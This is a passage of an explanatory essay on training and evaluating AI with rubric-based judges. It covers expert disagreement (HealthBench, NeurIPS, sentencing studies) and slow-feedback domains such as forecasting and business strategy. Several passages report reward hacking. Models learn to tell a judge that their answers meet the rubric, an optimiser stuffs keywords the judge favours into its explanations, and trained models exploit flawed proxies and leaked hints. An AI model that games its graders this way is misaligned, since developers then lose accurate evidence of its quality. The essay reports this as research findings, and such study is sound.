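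Their fix has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer gets the lowest of the three. The system also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts the weights during training. Compared with ordinary rubric training, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6.0 to 20.4 points and an accuracy score on the harder HealthBench questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

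The 20-point gain is less impressive than it looks. Gemma-e2b, a small Google model, reached 51.6 percent with ordinary training and 72.0 percent with the repair, but a different version of the training algorithm reached 70.8 percent without the repair. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench score by only 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon trained each model once, so some or all of a difference this small could be luck.

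Models can also learn to persuade the judge to give undeserved credit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly stated that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2 percent of groups, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. To address this, the researchers made the judge quote the text that supported each award.

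Adjusting a judge to match human graders may not make it reliable on new work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's instructions on a sample of 15 software projects until it agreed with human graders 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement fell to 51.9 percent. An automatic optimiser also began packing keywords the judge favoured into a standard opening for every explanation.

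### Better scores and worse answers

Accurate marking doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model they had trained using the strong judge with the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it compared the answers without them.

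On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90 percent of their weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6 percent was on being correct or leaving something out. This measure of quality depends on a panel of AI judges, although the panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

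Some fixes change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty criteria before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, a method by other researchers that randomly omits some criteria at each step so the model doesn't train against a fixed list. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add missing criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way the points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* measures how well the answers meet detailed criteria for each question, much like those used in training. *Appropriateness* measures whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular patient, using separate criteria written by physicians. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria.

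Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the reply shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text. Two AI judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66 and 94 percent of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

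The incentive was visible before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower it at all. A model could therefore omit the most important advice and still raise its score by naming a few more items.

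Their fix, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. The settlement rubric could put the calculation, the recommendation and the warning against promises in one group and the other two criteria in another. The thorough memo with the wrong advice would then score 0.26 instead of 0.74, and the short memo would still score 0.74.

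To test whether the adding up was really to blame, the researchers changed one feature of the training at a time:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria weighted more heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
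| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and the full repair recovered less than 40 percent. The score still sums the groups' points, so it still favors longer answers, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. When judging without a rubric, one of the two judges preferred ProRubric and the other preferred the untrained model.

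Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the same reversal to failures that the rubrics didn't mention. Both explanations seem partly right. Changing only how the points combine reduces the damage a good deal, but most of it remains, and someone would still have to write criteria that penalise the unmentioned failures.

The rubrics helped more when the researchers used them to choose answers for Qwen3-4B to imitate. Each answer came from the same dataset and had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score, although accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by about five points. Choosing the best of six answers probably gives a model less opportunity to exploit a rubric's flaws than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

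### What a rubric can and can't capture

Rubrics work well for checking whether an answer includes particular facts and steps, and training makes models better at including them. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model went from meeting 27.6 percent of such criteria to meeting 42.5 percent.

Mistakes are harder to list, because an answer can go wrong in far more ways than anyone can anticipate. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suggest that the pitfalls were too vague to be useful, because predicting a model's worst errors often takes a human expert. This may also explain a result in the survey by Chen and colleagues, where replacing a model's rubrics with human ones improved the judges' accuracy by 27 percent on average in one set of difficult comparisons. The models' rubrics had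 focused on features such as format and length, and often missed unstated requirements such as safety.

A rubric can also lead the judge to overlook whatever the rubric omits. The same survey reports that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary examples but less accurate on examples designed to fool them. It also cites a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that is uncorrelated with the list's scores. The proof has limited practical force, since that standard might be one that nobody holds, and a developer can write a new list for each question. But writing each list requires a person or model that can already identify what matters for that question.

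Proportion is especially hard to capture in a rubric. The fever answer may well have contained the right advice somewhere, but a worried parent needed it in the first line. The effect varies by type of work. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers couldn't explain the increase in writing. Perhaps those models worked the extra material into the piece instead of adding it at the end.

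The single overall mark did better than the weighted sum in both that study and *Rubrics as Rewards*. It lets the judge consider how the parts of an answer fit together, including whether a thorough memo reaches the wrong conclusion. But to grade settlement advice this way, the judge would need much of the legal judgment that the developer is trying to teach the model.

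## How much experts disagree, and whether that limits AI

Developers can ask human experts for the judgment that an AI judge lacks, but experts often disagree about the same piece of work. If two senior litigators give a settlement memo opposite grades, the developer has to decide which grade to use in training, and it's unclear how anyone could tell that a model had become better than both. The evidence suggests that disagreement limits the scores a good model can get and makes progress harder to see, but doesn't necessarily limit the model's ability. Some researchers conclude instead that AI can't exceed the level at which experts agree.

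### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is *percent agreement*, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. It can look impressive even when much of the agreement is luck. Suppose two doctors review the same AI answers to patients' questions. Each approves 60 percent of the answers, and they agree on 70 percent. If both had approved answers at random, they would both have approved 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent and both rejected 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, so they would have agreed on 52 percent anyway. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

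kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two doctors, kappa is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can also make graders look worse than they are when nearly every case gets the same verdict, because chance agreement is then very high. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 89 percent of one set of labels, but a version of kappa for three graders was only 0.25. The formula put chance agreement at about 85 percent, so a few disputed items had a large effect. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) recommends reporting the margin of error and the pattern of disagreements alongside any single figure.

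### How often experts agree

HealthBench, the set of health conversations used in several of the rubric experiments, provides some of the best data on how often doctors disagree. Graders mark each of its criteria as met or not met. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. The marks covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer. Usually two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

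Researchers are no more consistent when they review each other's work. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees without telling reviewers which papers were duplicates. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which was larger. The chance agreement and kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

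| Judgment | Cases | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians marking HealthBench criteria | 29,511 | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 166 | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 882 | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |

The NeurIPS committees agreed mostly about which papers to reject. In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 77 percent figure is slightly too high because it counts 118 papers as agreements that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 percent. They disagreed most about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common.

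The most thorough study of lawyers judging the same file is *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), which sent 20 real case files, with the names changed, to 50 federal judges in and around New York. In one case the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. At least twelve judges gave 15 years or more and at least twelve gave eight years or less, so the disagreement wasn't due to a few eccentrics. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

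*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, collects many such results. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. Their best-known example comes from an insurance company, where about 50 underwriters each read realistic cases and set a price, as Kahneman recounts in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The researchers then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two.

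*How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55 percent in premiums, roughly the difference between $10,000 and $17,600. Claims adjusters who assessed identical claims differed by 43 percent. In a survey for the book, 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected among experts, and their median answer was 10 percent.

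*Noise* also draws on *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), a survey in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average prison term was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. Each judge saw only seven facts about a case, so fuller files might have removed some of this variation. The New York study used real files, and its results suggest that much of the variation would have remained.

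### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree partly because they are careless or inconsistent. The clearest test of this is to show the same expert the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a test in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer) repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. This disagreement is noise, because a pathologist who contradicts herself has no reason to prefer either answer.

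Disagreement can also come from an ambiguous question. Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. When the conversation left out relevant facts or had unclear wording, the graders split on 28.0 percent of cases. When the facts were clear but medicine had no settled answer, they split on 13.4 percent, almost the same as the 13.2 percent for conversations with no uncertainty. Doctors can perhaps agree that a good answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but they have more trouble agreeing on what to tell a patient who hasn't mentioned her age or other medicines.

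Vague answers also lead graders to disagree. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the difficult cases often involved answers that were broadly plausible but didn't say when to seek emergency care or what follow-up the patient needed. One grader may think such an answer implies the required point, and another may not. A developer can reduce this disagreement by adding facts to the question or tightening the criterion, which is cheaper than hiring more graders. This may not help much, because the labels for uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in whether HealthBench graders disagreed. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation came from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

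Experts with different values can disagree even when they are careful and have all the facts. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, such as deterring others, rehabilitating the offender or keeping a dangerous person off the streets. A majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets generally gave the longest sentences, and those who hoped for rehabilitation the shortest. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalising. But judges' broader views on the purpose of punishment also helped predict how severe their sentences were.

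Rules can make people with different values agree. Congress introduced sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, and the disparity between judges fell. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines optional in 2005, the disparity doubled, strategy+business reports. A developer could similarly tell graders how cautious legal advice should be. The graders would then agree more often, but only because the developer had chosen an answer to a question about values, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the answer is right.

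All three causes seem to be present at NeurIPS. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of responses, these reviewers called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Some of the real disputes were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

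It's hard to remove the noise without also removing legitimate differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. They warn against trying to eliminate this variation, because reviewers with identical tastes would reject the same kinds of good paper every year.

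### What a panel can recover

Averaging the verdicts of several graders can remove much of the random error. Suppose graders must decide whether a memo's advice is sound, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

So the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With eleven graders it is right 92 percent of the time.

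The calculation fails when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the memos are written so confidently that each grader judges only 10 percent of them correctly, while each judges 90 percent of the others correctly. A single grader is still right 70 percent of the time, but a panel hardly helps:

| Number of graders | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared weakness for confident memos |
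|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |

Percent agreement would make the biased graders look better, because any two of them would agree 82 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the independent graders. A developer who picked the group with higher agreement would get the one whose mistakes can't be fixed by adding graders. Cortes and Lawrence make the same point about peer review. Two committees that accepted papers by counting references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless.

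Real panels probably share some errors. In 2014, the average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that they ranked papers identically and 0 would mean that their scores were unrelated. If half of each reviewer's score was a private opinion, independent of the others, averaging three reviewers should have raised the correlation to about 0.75. The correlation may have been lower than that because reviewers influenced one another during discussion, which would make a committee look more certain than it should be. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

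Kahneman and Sibony advise people to write down their judgments before discussing them. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that if a boss speaks first, her colleagues' estimates will drift towards hers. Making judgments separately prevents this drift, but it doesn't remove the biases that experts share from the same training or profession. Kahneman and Sibony also suggest comparing two pieces of work instead of scoring each on a scale, since experts may interpret "four out of five" differently.

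Panels are more useful for testing a model than for training it. By the formula given earlier for random errors, training with a grader who is right 70 percent of the time takes about six times as many answers as training with a perfect grader. A panel of five such graders cuts this to about 2.2 times as many answers, but each answer then needs five grades, so training takes about eleven times as many grades as it would with a perfect grader. If experts cost more than computing, it's cheaper to have one expert grade each answer and let the errors average out over many answers. But a developer who needs to know whether a particular answer is right has to pay for the panel.

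### The argument for a ceiling

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that the level of agreement between human labellers is roughly the upper limit on a model's performance. The researchers had people label tweets by sentiment, then compared a program's performance with how well the labellers agreed. The argument is appealing because the model is both trained and scored on human labels.

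However, the rate at which experts agree doesn't strictly limit even a model's score. Suppose again that graders are right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors. Two of them will agree on 58 percent of memos, since both are right 49 percent of the time and both are wrong 9 percent of the time. A model that is always right will agree with a grader 70 percent of the time, so it will score higher than another expert would. But to a tester who didn't know the right answers, it would seem wrong about 30 percent of the memos.

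Errors in the grades also hide improvement. In the same example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time would score 66 percent, so eliminating its last mistakes would raise its score by only four points. Measured against a panel of five, the gain would be about seven points. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation by Chen and colleagues that when experts reproduce the reference answers only 70 percent of the time, an AI system's measured agreement with those answers could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

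HealthBench may already have this problem. Its automatic grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the grader's imperfect score mainly to disagreement among the physicians. That's plausible, but the score can't show whether GPT-4.1 grades as well as a typical physician or considerably better.

Learning from experts who disagree doesn't have to limit a model's ability, as long as their errors are random. A model trained on thousands of grades can learn what good answers have in common, even if any single grade may be wrong. Rad and colleagues' small model, for example, improved despite its checker's random errors. But if graders share an error, a model can learn it as easily as good judgment.

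Scoring above the usual level of agreement between experts doesn't prove that a model is more skilled than they are. In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), a model learned to classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal, and on one dataset it scored above that level. The researchers explain that a single team had labelled the recordings, so the model could learn that team's habits. It may have become better at predicting the team's labels without becoming better at reading the recordings. The researchers suggest collecting labels from a wider range of experts and comparing them with what later happened to the patients.

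### When the model is better than its graders

A model that surpasses its graders will sometimes lose marks for being right. Suppose a large panel misjudges a quarter of the memos it reads because they sound confident, and two models are scored on how often they agree with the panel. One model judges every memo correctly, so it scores 75 percent. The other has learned to reproduce the panel's verdicts, so it scores 100 percent although it's right only 75 percent of the time. A developer who relied on these scores would release the worse model. Training with them would also push the better model towards the panel's mistakes.

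Graders may have particular trouble with excellent work. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. Rejected papers with higher review scores later received somewhat more citations, but scores and citations had no significant relationship among accepted papers. The most cited of the rejected papers they traced had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a relationship harder to detect. But the result fits the committees' failure to agree on the best papers. If other experts are like these reviewers, their grades will become less informative as AI's work improves.

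Experts' preferences also don't prove that an answer is correct. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which physicians preferred a language model's answers to those of other clinicians on most measures. The model may have given better medical advice, or the physicians may have liked its fuller explanations. Researchers have compared AI with law professors blind, which stops graders from favouring an answer because of who wrote it, but the graders can still be wrong about the law. The same applies to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where expert graders also disagree with each other.

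A single acceptance by experts is even weaker evidence when the developer can choose which results to report. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper rejected by one of two committees had a 14.9 percent chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submitted five AI-written papers of that standard would have about a 55 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors grade the results. Those authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could check the work in more detail than most reviewers. But they also knew that AI had written it, and they may have preferred their own approach.

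Graders' reasons can be more useful than their votes. If four reviewers like a proof and a fifth finds a mistake in it, a majority vote accepts the proof, even though the other four could probably confirm the mistake if shown it. Graders can learn in this way from a model that is better than they are, as when a model finds errors in the reference solutions used to mark it. A litigator could similarly show her colleagues that a settlement memo gets a deadline wrong. But if she objects only that the memo is too cautious, they can understand her reasons and still disagree.

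## Outcomes that arrive late or cannot be attributed, as in business strategy

When experts disagree about a piece of work, a developer could ignore their opinions and wait to see how it turns out. This works well for weather forecasts, which can soon be checked against the actual weather, but much less well for business strategy.

### Why results are poor teachers

Suppose the board of a furniture maker must decide whether to buy a smaller rival. As with the decision to settle a lawsuit, the result could take years to appear, and the board would never see what the other choice would have produced. The board would also make this decision only once, so good and bad luck couldn't average out. If it bought the rival and profits then fell, the cause might be the purchase, a slump in house sales or a competitor's price cut.

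A developer who graded strategic advice by later profits would therefore have a very noisy grader. Suppose good decisions succeed 52 percent of the time and bad ones 50 percent. By the formula given earlier for random errors, training would need about 2,500 times as many samples as with a perfect grader.

The results may also come from an unusual set of cases. Most lawsuits settle, often because both sides expect the same verdict, so the disputes that reach trial are mostly ones whose outcome is in doubt. Imagine 500 disputes in which the claimant has a signed contract and would win 90 percent of the time in court. The defendants settle 480 of them. In the 20 that go to trial, the defendant has some unusual defence, and the claimant wins half. If claimants without a contract also win half their trials, a model trained on verdicts would learn that a signed contract makes no difference.

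Businesses face versions of this problem too. A board sees how its purchases turned out, but not how the deals it declined would have turned out. An investor may hear that a startup she rejected has failed, but it may have failed because investors rejected it.

### How many results it takes

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many cases it takes to detect an improvement when comparing two groups:

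cases per group = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the success rate and *d* is the improvement. The 16 comes from rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise in success from 50 to 52 percent, each group needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.02² = 10,000 cases.

The table shows how long it would take to collect enough cases for both groups at a call centre that handles 5,000 calls a day, a law firm that handles 200 disputes a year and a board that makes two major decisions a year.

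| Rise in success rate | Cases in both groups | Call centre | Law firm | Board of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 20,000 | 4 days | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| 50% to 60% | 800 | Under a day | 4 years | 400 years |
| 50% to 70% | 200 | Under a day | 1 year | 100 years |

These times don't include the wait for each result, which may be minutes for a call and years for an acquisition. The call centre can also send calls at random to an AI system or a person, so it knows what caused any difference in results. The law firm could do this with some of its routine disputes, but a board can't decide at random which rivals to buy.

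Pooling decisions from thousands of companies would provide enough cases, but it wouldn't show whether buying a rival helped, because companies that buy rivals may already be richer or better managed than companies that don't.

### Using an early measurement instead

A proxy outcome can shorten the wait and reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose a new pricing policy raises the share of customers who reorder from 50 to 60 percent, which eventually raises the share of profitable shops from 50 to 52 percent. Detecting the policy's effect would take 800 cases by counting reorders, instead of 20,000 by counting profitable shops.

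The proxy must predict the final result and capture the decision's whole effect on it. Customers who reorder may usually be profitable, but a steep discount could increase reorders while losing money on each one. If two policies produce the same number of reorders but different profits, reorders don't capture the whole effect. Medical researchers face the same problem with early clinical endpoints.

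Reward hacking can make a previously reliable proxy unreliable. For instance, a model trained to increase reorders may learn to offer steep discounts. Testing a proxy requires many past decisions for which both the early measurement and the final result are known. Boards have very few of these, unlike call centres, which have plenty.

### Replaying the past and simulating the alternative

Developers can avoid the wait by testing a model on past decisions. They give it only the information available at the time, ask for a prediction and compare it with what happened. The danger is leakage, in which the model gets the answer some other way. For example, if its training data includes reports of a merger's failure, the model may appear to have predicted it.

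Using events from after the model's training data ends removes this source of leakage, but not others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used fixed monthly archives of news instead of ordinary search engines, because publishers update old articles and later events can affect the order of search results. They also had language models turn news articles into forecasting questions, and more than 40 percent of the selected questions revealed something about the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. When they left these leaks in, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints.

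Hiding the answer also doesn't reveal what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. If the furniture maker bought its rival, a replay can test a prediction of the merged company's profits but not advice to walk away from the deal.

Simulation can show what would have happened under a different decision. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, that uses the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can compare the outcomes of both choices and repeat each run as often as they like.

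Simulations are limited because their designers decide what works. If they assume that mergers save money, a model trained in the simulation will learn to recommend mergers. Allen and McDonald found that language models outperformed people in a business simulation. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) object in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that the experiment tests performance under known payoffs rather than foresight about uncertain events.

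### Training on forecasts that have resolved

Developers have had more success with forecasting questions whose answers are now known, such as who won an election. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a model gives an event a probability *p*, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't.

This score rewards honest forecasts. If a model estimates that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 70 percent, 0.25 if it reports 50 percent and 0.30 if it reports 100 percent. One result can't show whether 70 percent was right, but over many questions the best strategy is to report what the evidence supports.

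An early experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained models on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. The best version, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 and outperformed much larger models. In simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, it made a profit of $52, a 10 percent return.

Yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal, because a model that reasons badly can still be right half the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore used open-ended questions, such as who a country's next prime minister will be, and generated 52,183 of them from about 248,000 news articles. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on these questions was competitive with much larger commercial models.

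In *AlphaBet*, a newer system, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to look for evidence. They gave GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, 1,028 Polymarket events that had resolved after its release. The model forecast each event on several dates, searching only the news published by then, and received a score for every forecast, so one outcome could be used to score about four forecasts.

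They then tested it on 230 later events. The scores below add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they aren't comparable with the 0.190 above.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Most likely answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
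| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger commercial model | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the result. This is encouraging for work with slow feedback, although four forecasts of the same election are all scored against one result, which luck may have affected. The trained model was still less accurate than the betting crowd. On a typical question, it assigned the correct answer about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half before training.

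The model learned more about how confident to be than about how to find useful articles. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. When the researchers gave a single model the articles that each version had found, it scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained version's articles.

Ye and colleagues also found that the standard training formula can make a model overconfident. GRPO, the method described earlier, divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80 percent. Small differences between these forecasts affect the score about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes this extra weight, so the cases where the event doesn't happen count for too little, and training pushes the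 model towards about 94 percent. When the researchers left out the division, the Brier score improved and the model picked the right answer about as often as before.

In *Do Your Own Research*, another October 2026 experiment, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a small model to search and forecast, using more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 percent of the cost. The difference in scores is too small to show which model is better, but matching a much more expensive model is still useful.

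### How AI compares with expert forecasters

In the newest comparison, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Chance alone would very often produce a difference at least this large (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

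In the spring results, Metaculus estimated from 99 shared questions that the AI team trailed the professionals by 1.25 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The AI systems couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they couldn't have copied them. The top system's developer described it as a program that runs several searches and combines forecasts from existing commercial models. If so, a developer may not need to train a model specifically on resolved forecasts to reach nearly expert level.

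In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Several AI systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate.

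Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this comparison. The company points out that the people in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are reasonable criticisms of ForecastBench. They apply less to the Metaculus results, which use current human forecasts.

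Good Judgment's other complaint is more relevant to strategy. It argues that decision-makers rarely ask questions like whether July will be the warmest on record. Metaculus questions also resolve within months and are clear enough to settle without much argument. A board wants to know what will happen over several years if it chooses one option over another.

Alexander explains why skill at ordinary forecasts may not be enough for this. "If we buy the rival, will our profits rise?" is a conditional question. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters.

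Even a good answer to the conditional question might mislead the board. Companies may buy rivals mainly when business is good, so purchases could predict higher profits without causing them. An AI forecaster could partly correct for this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which would be too tedious for a person. But only one combination will occur, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others. The Freeciv experiments may show how much less accurate AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones, at least in a game.

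### AI as a strategist and adviser

Early evidence on AI and strategy relied on graders rather than business results. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks about developing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of them and worked 25.1 percent faster, and graders rated their work over 40 percent higher. On a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

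GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. They also don't measure whether the shoe would have sold. Newer tests don't measure such outcomes either. APEX-Agents, for example, is a benchmark that includes consulting assignments, but it scores the finished work rather than what happens to the client.

Studies of AI judging business plans have compared its judgments with those of experts and with actual results. In earlier work that Csaszar and colleagues describe, language models' ratings of startup pitches had a 52 percent correlation with those of venture capitalists. That correlation can't show whether either set of ratings was right. For their newer study, Csaszar and colleagues had AI and people predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. They published the predictions before the fundraising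 ended, so no model could have known the results.

The models and people all read the same project summaries of about 500 words, which left out each project's name and the amount it had raised so far. Each of 19 language models compared every pair of projects in both orders. The researchers divided the same comparisons among 346 managers and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all the projects on camera, without AI or search engines.

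| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

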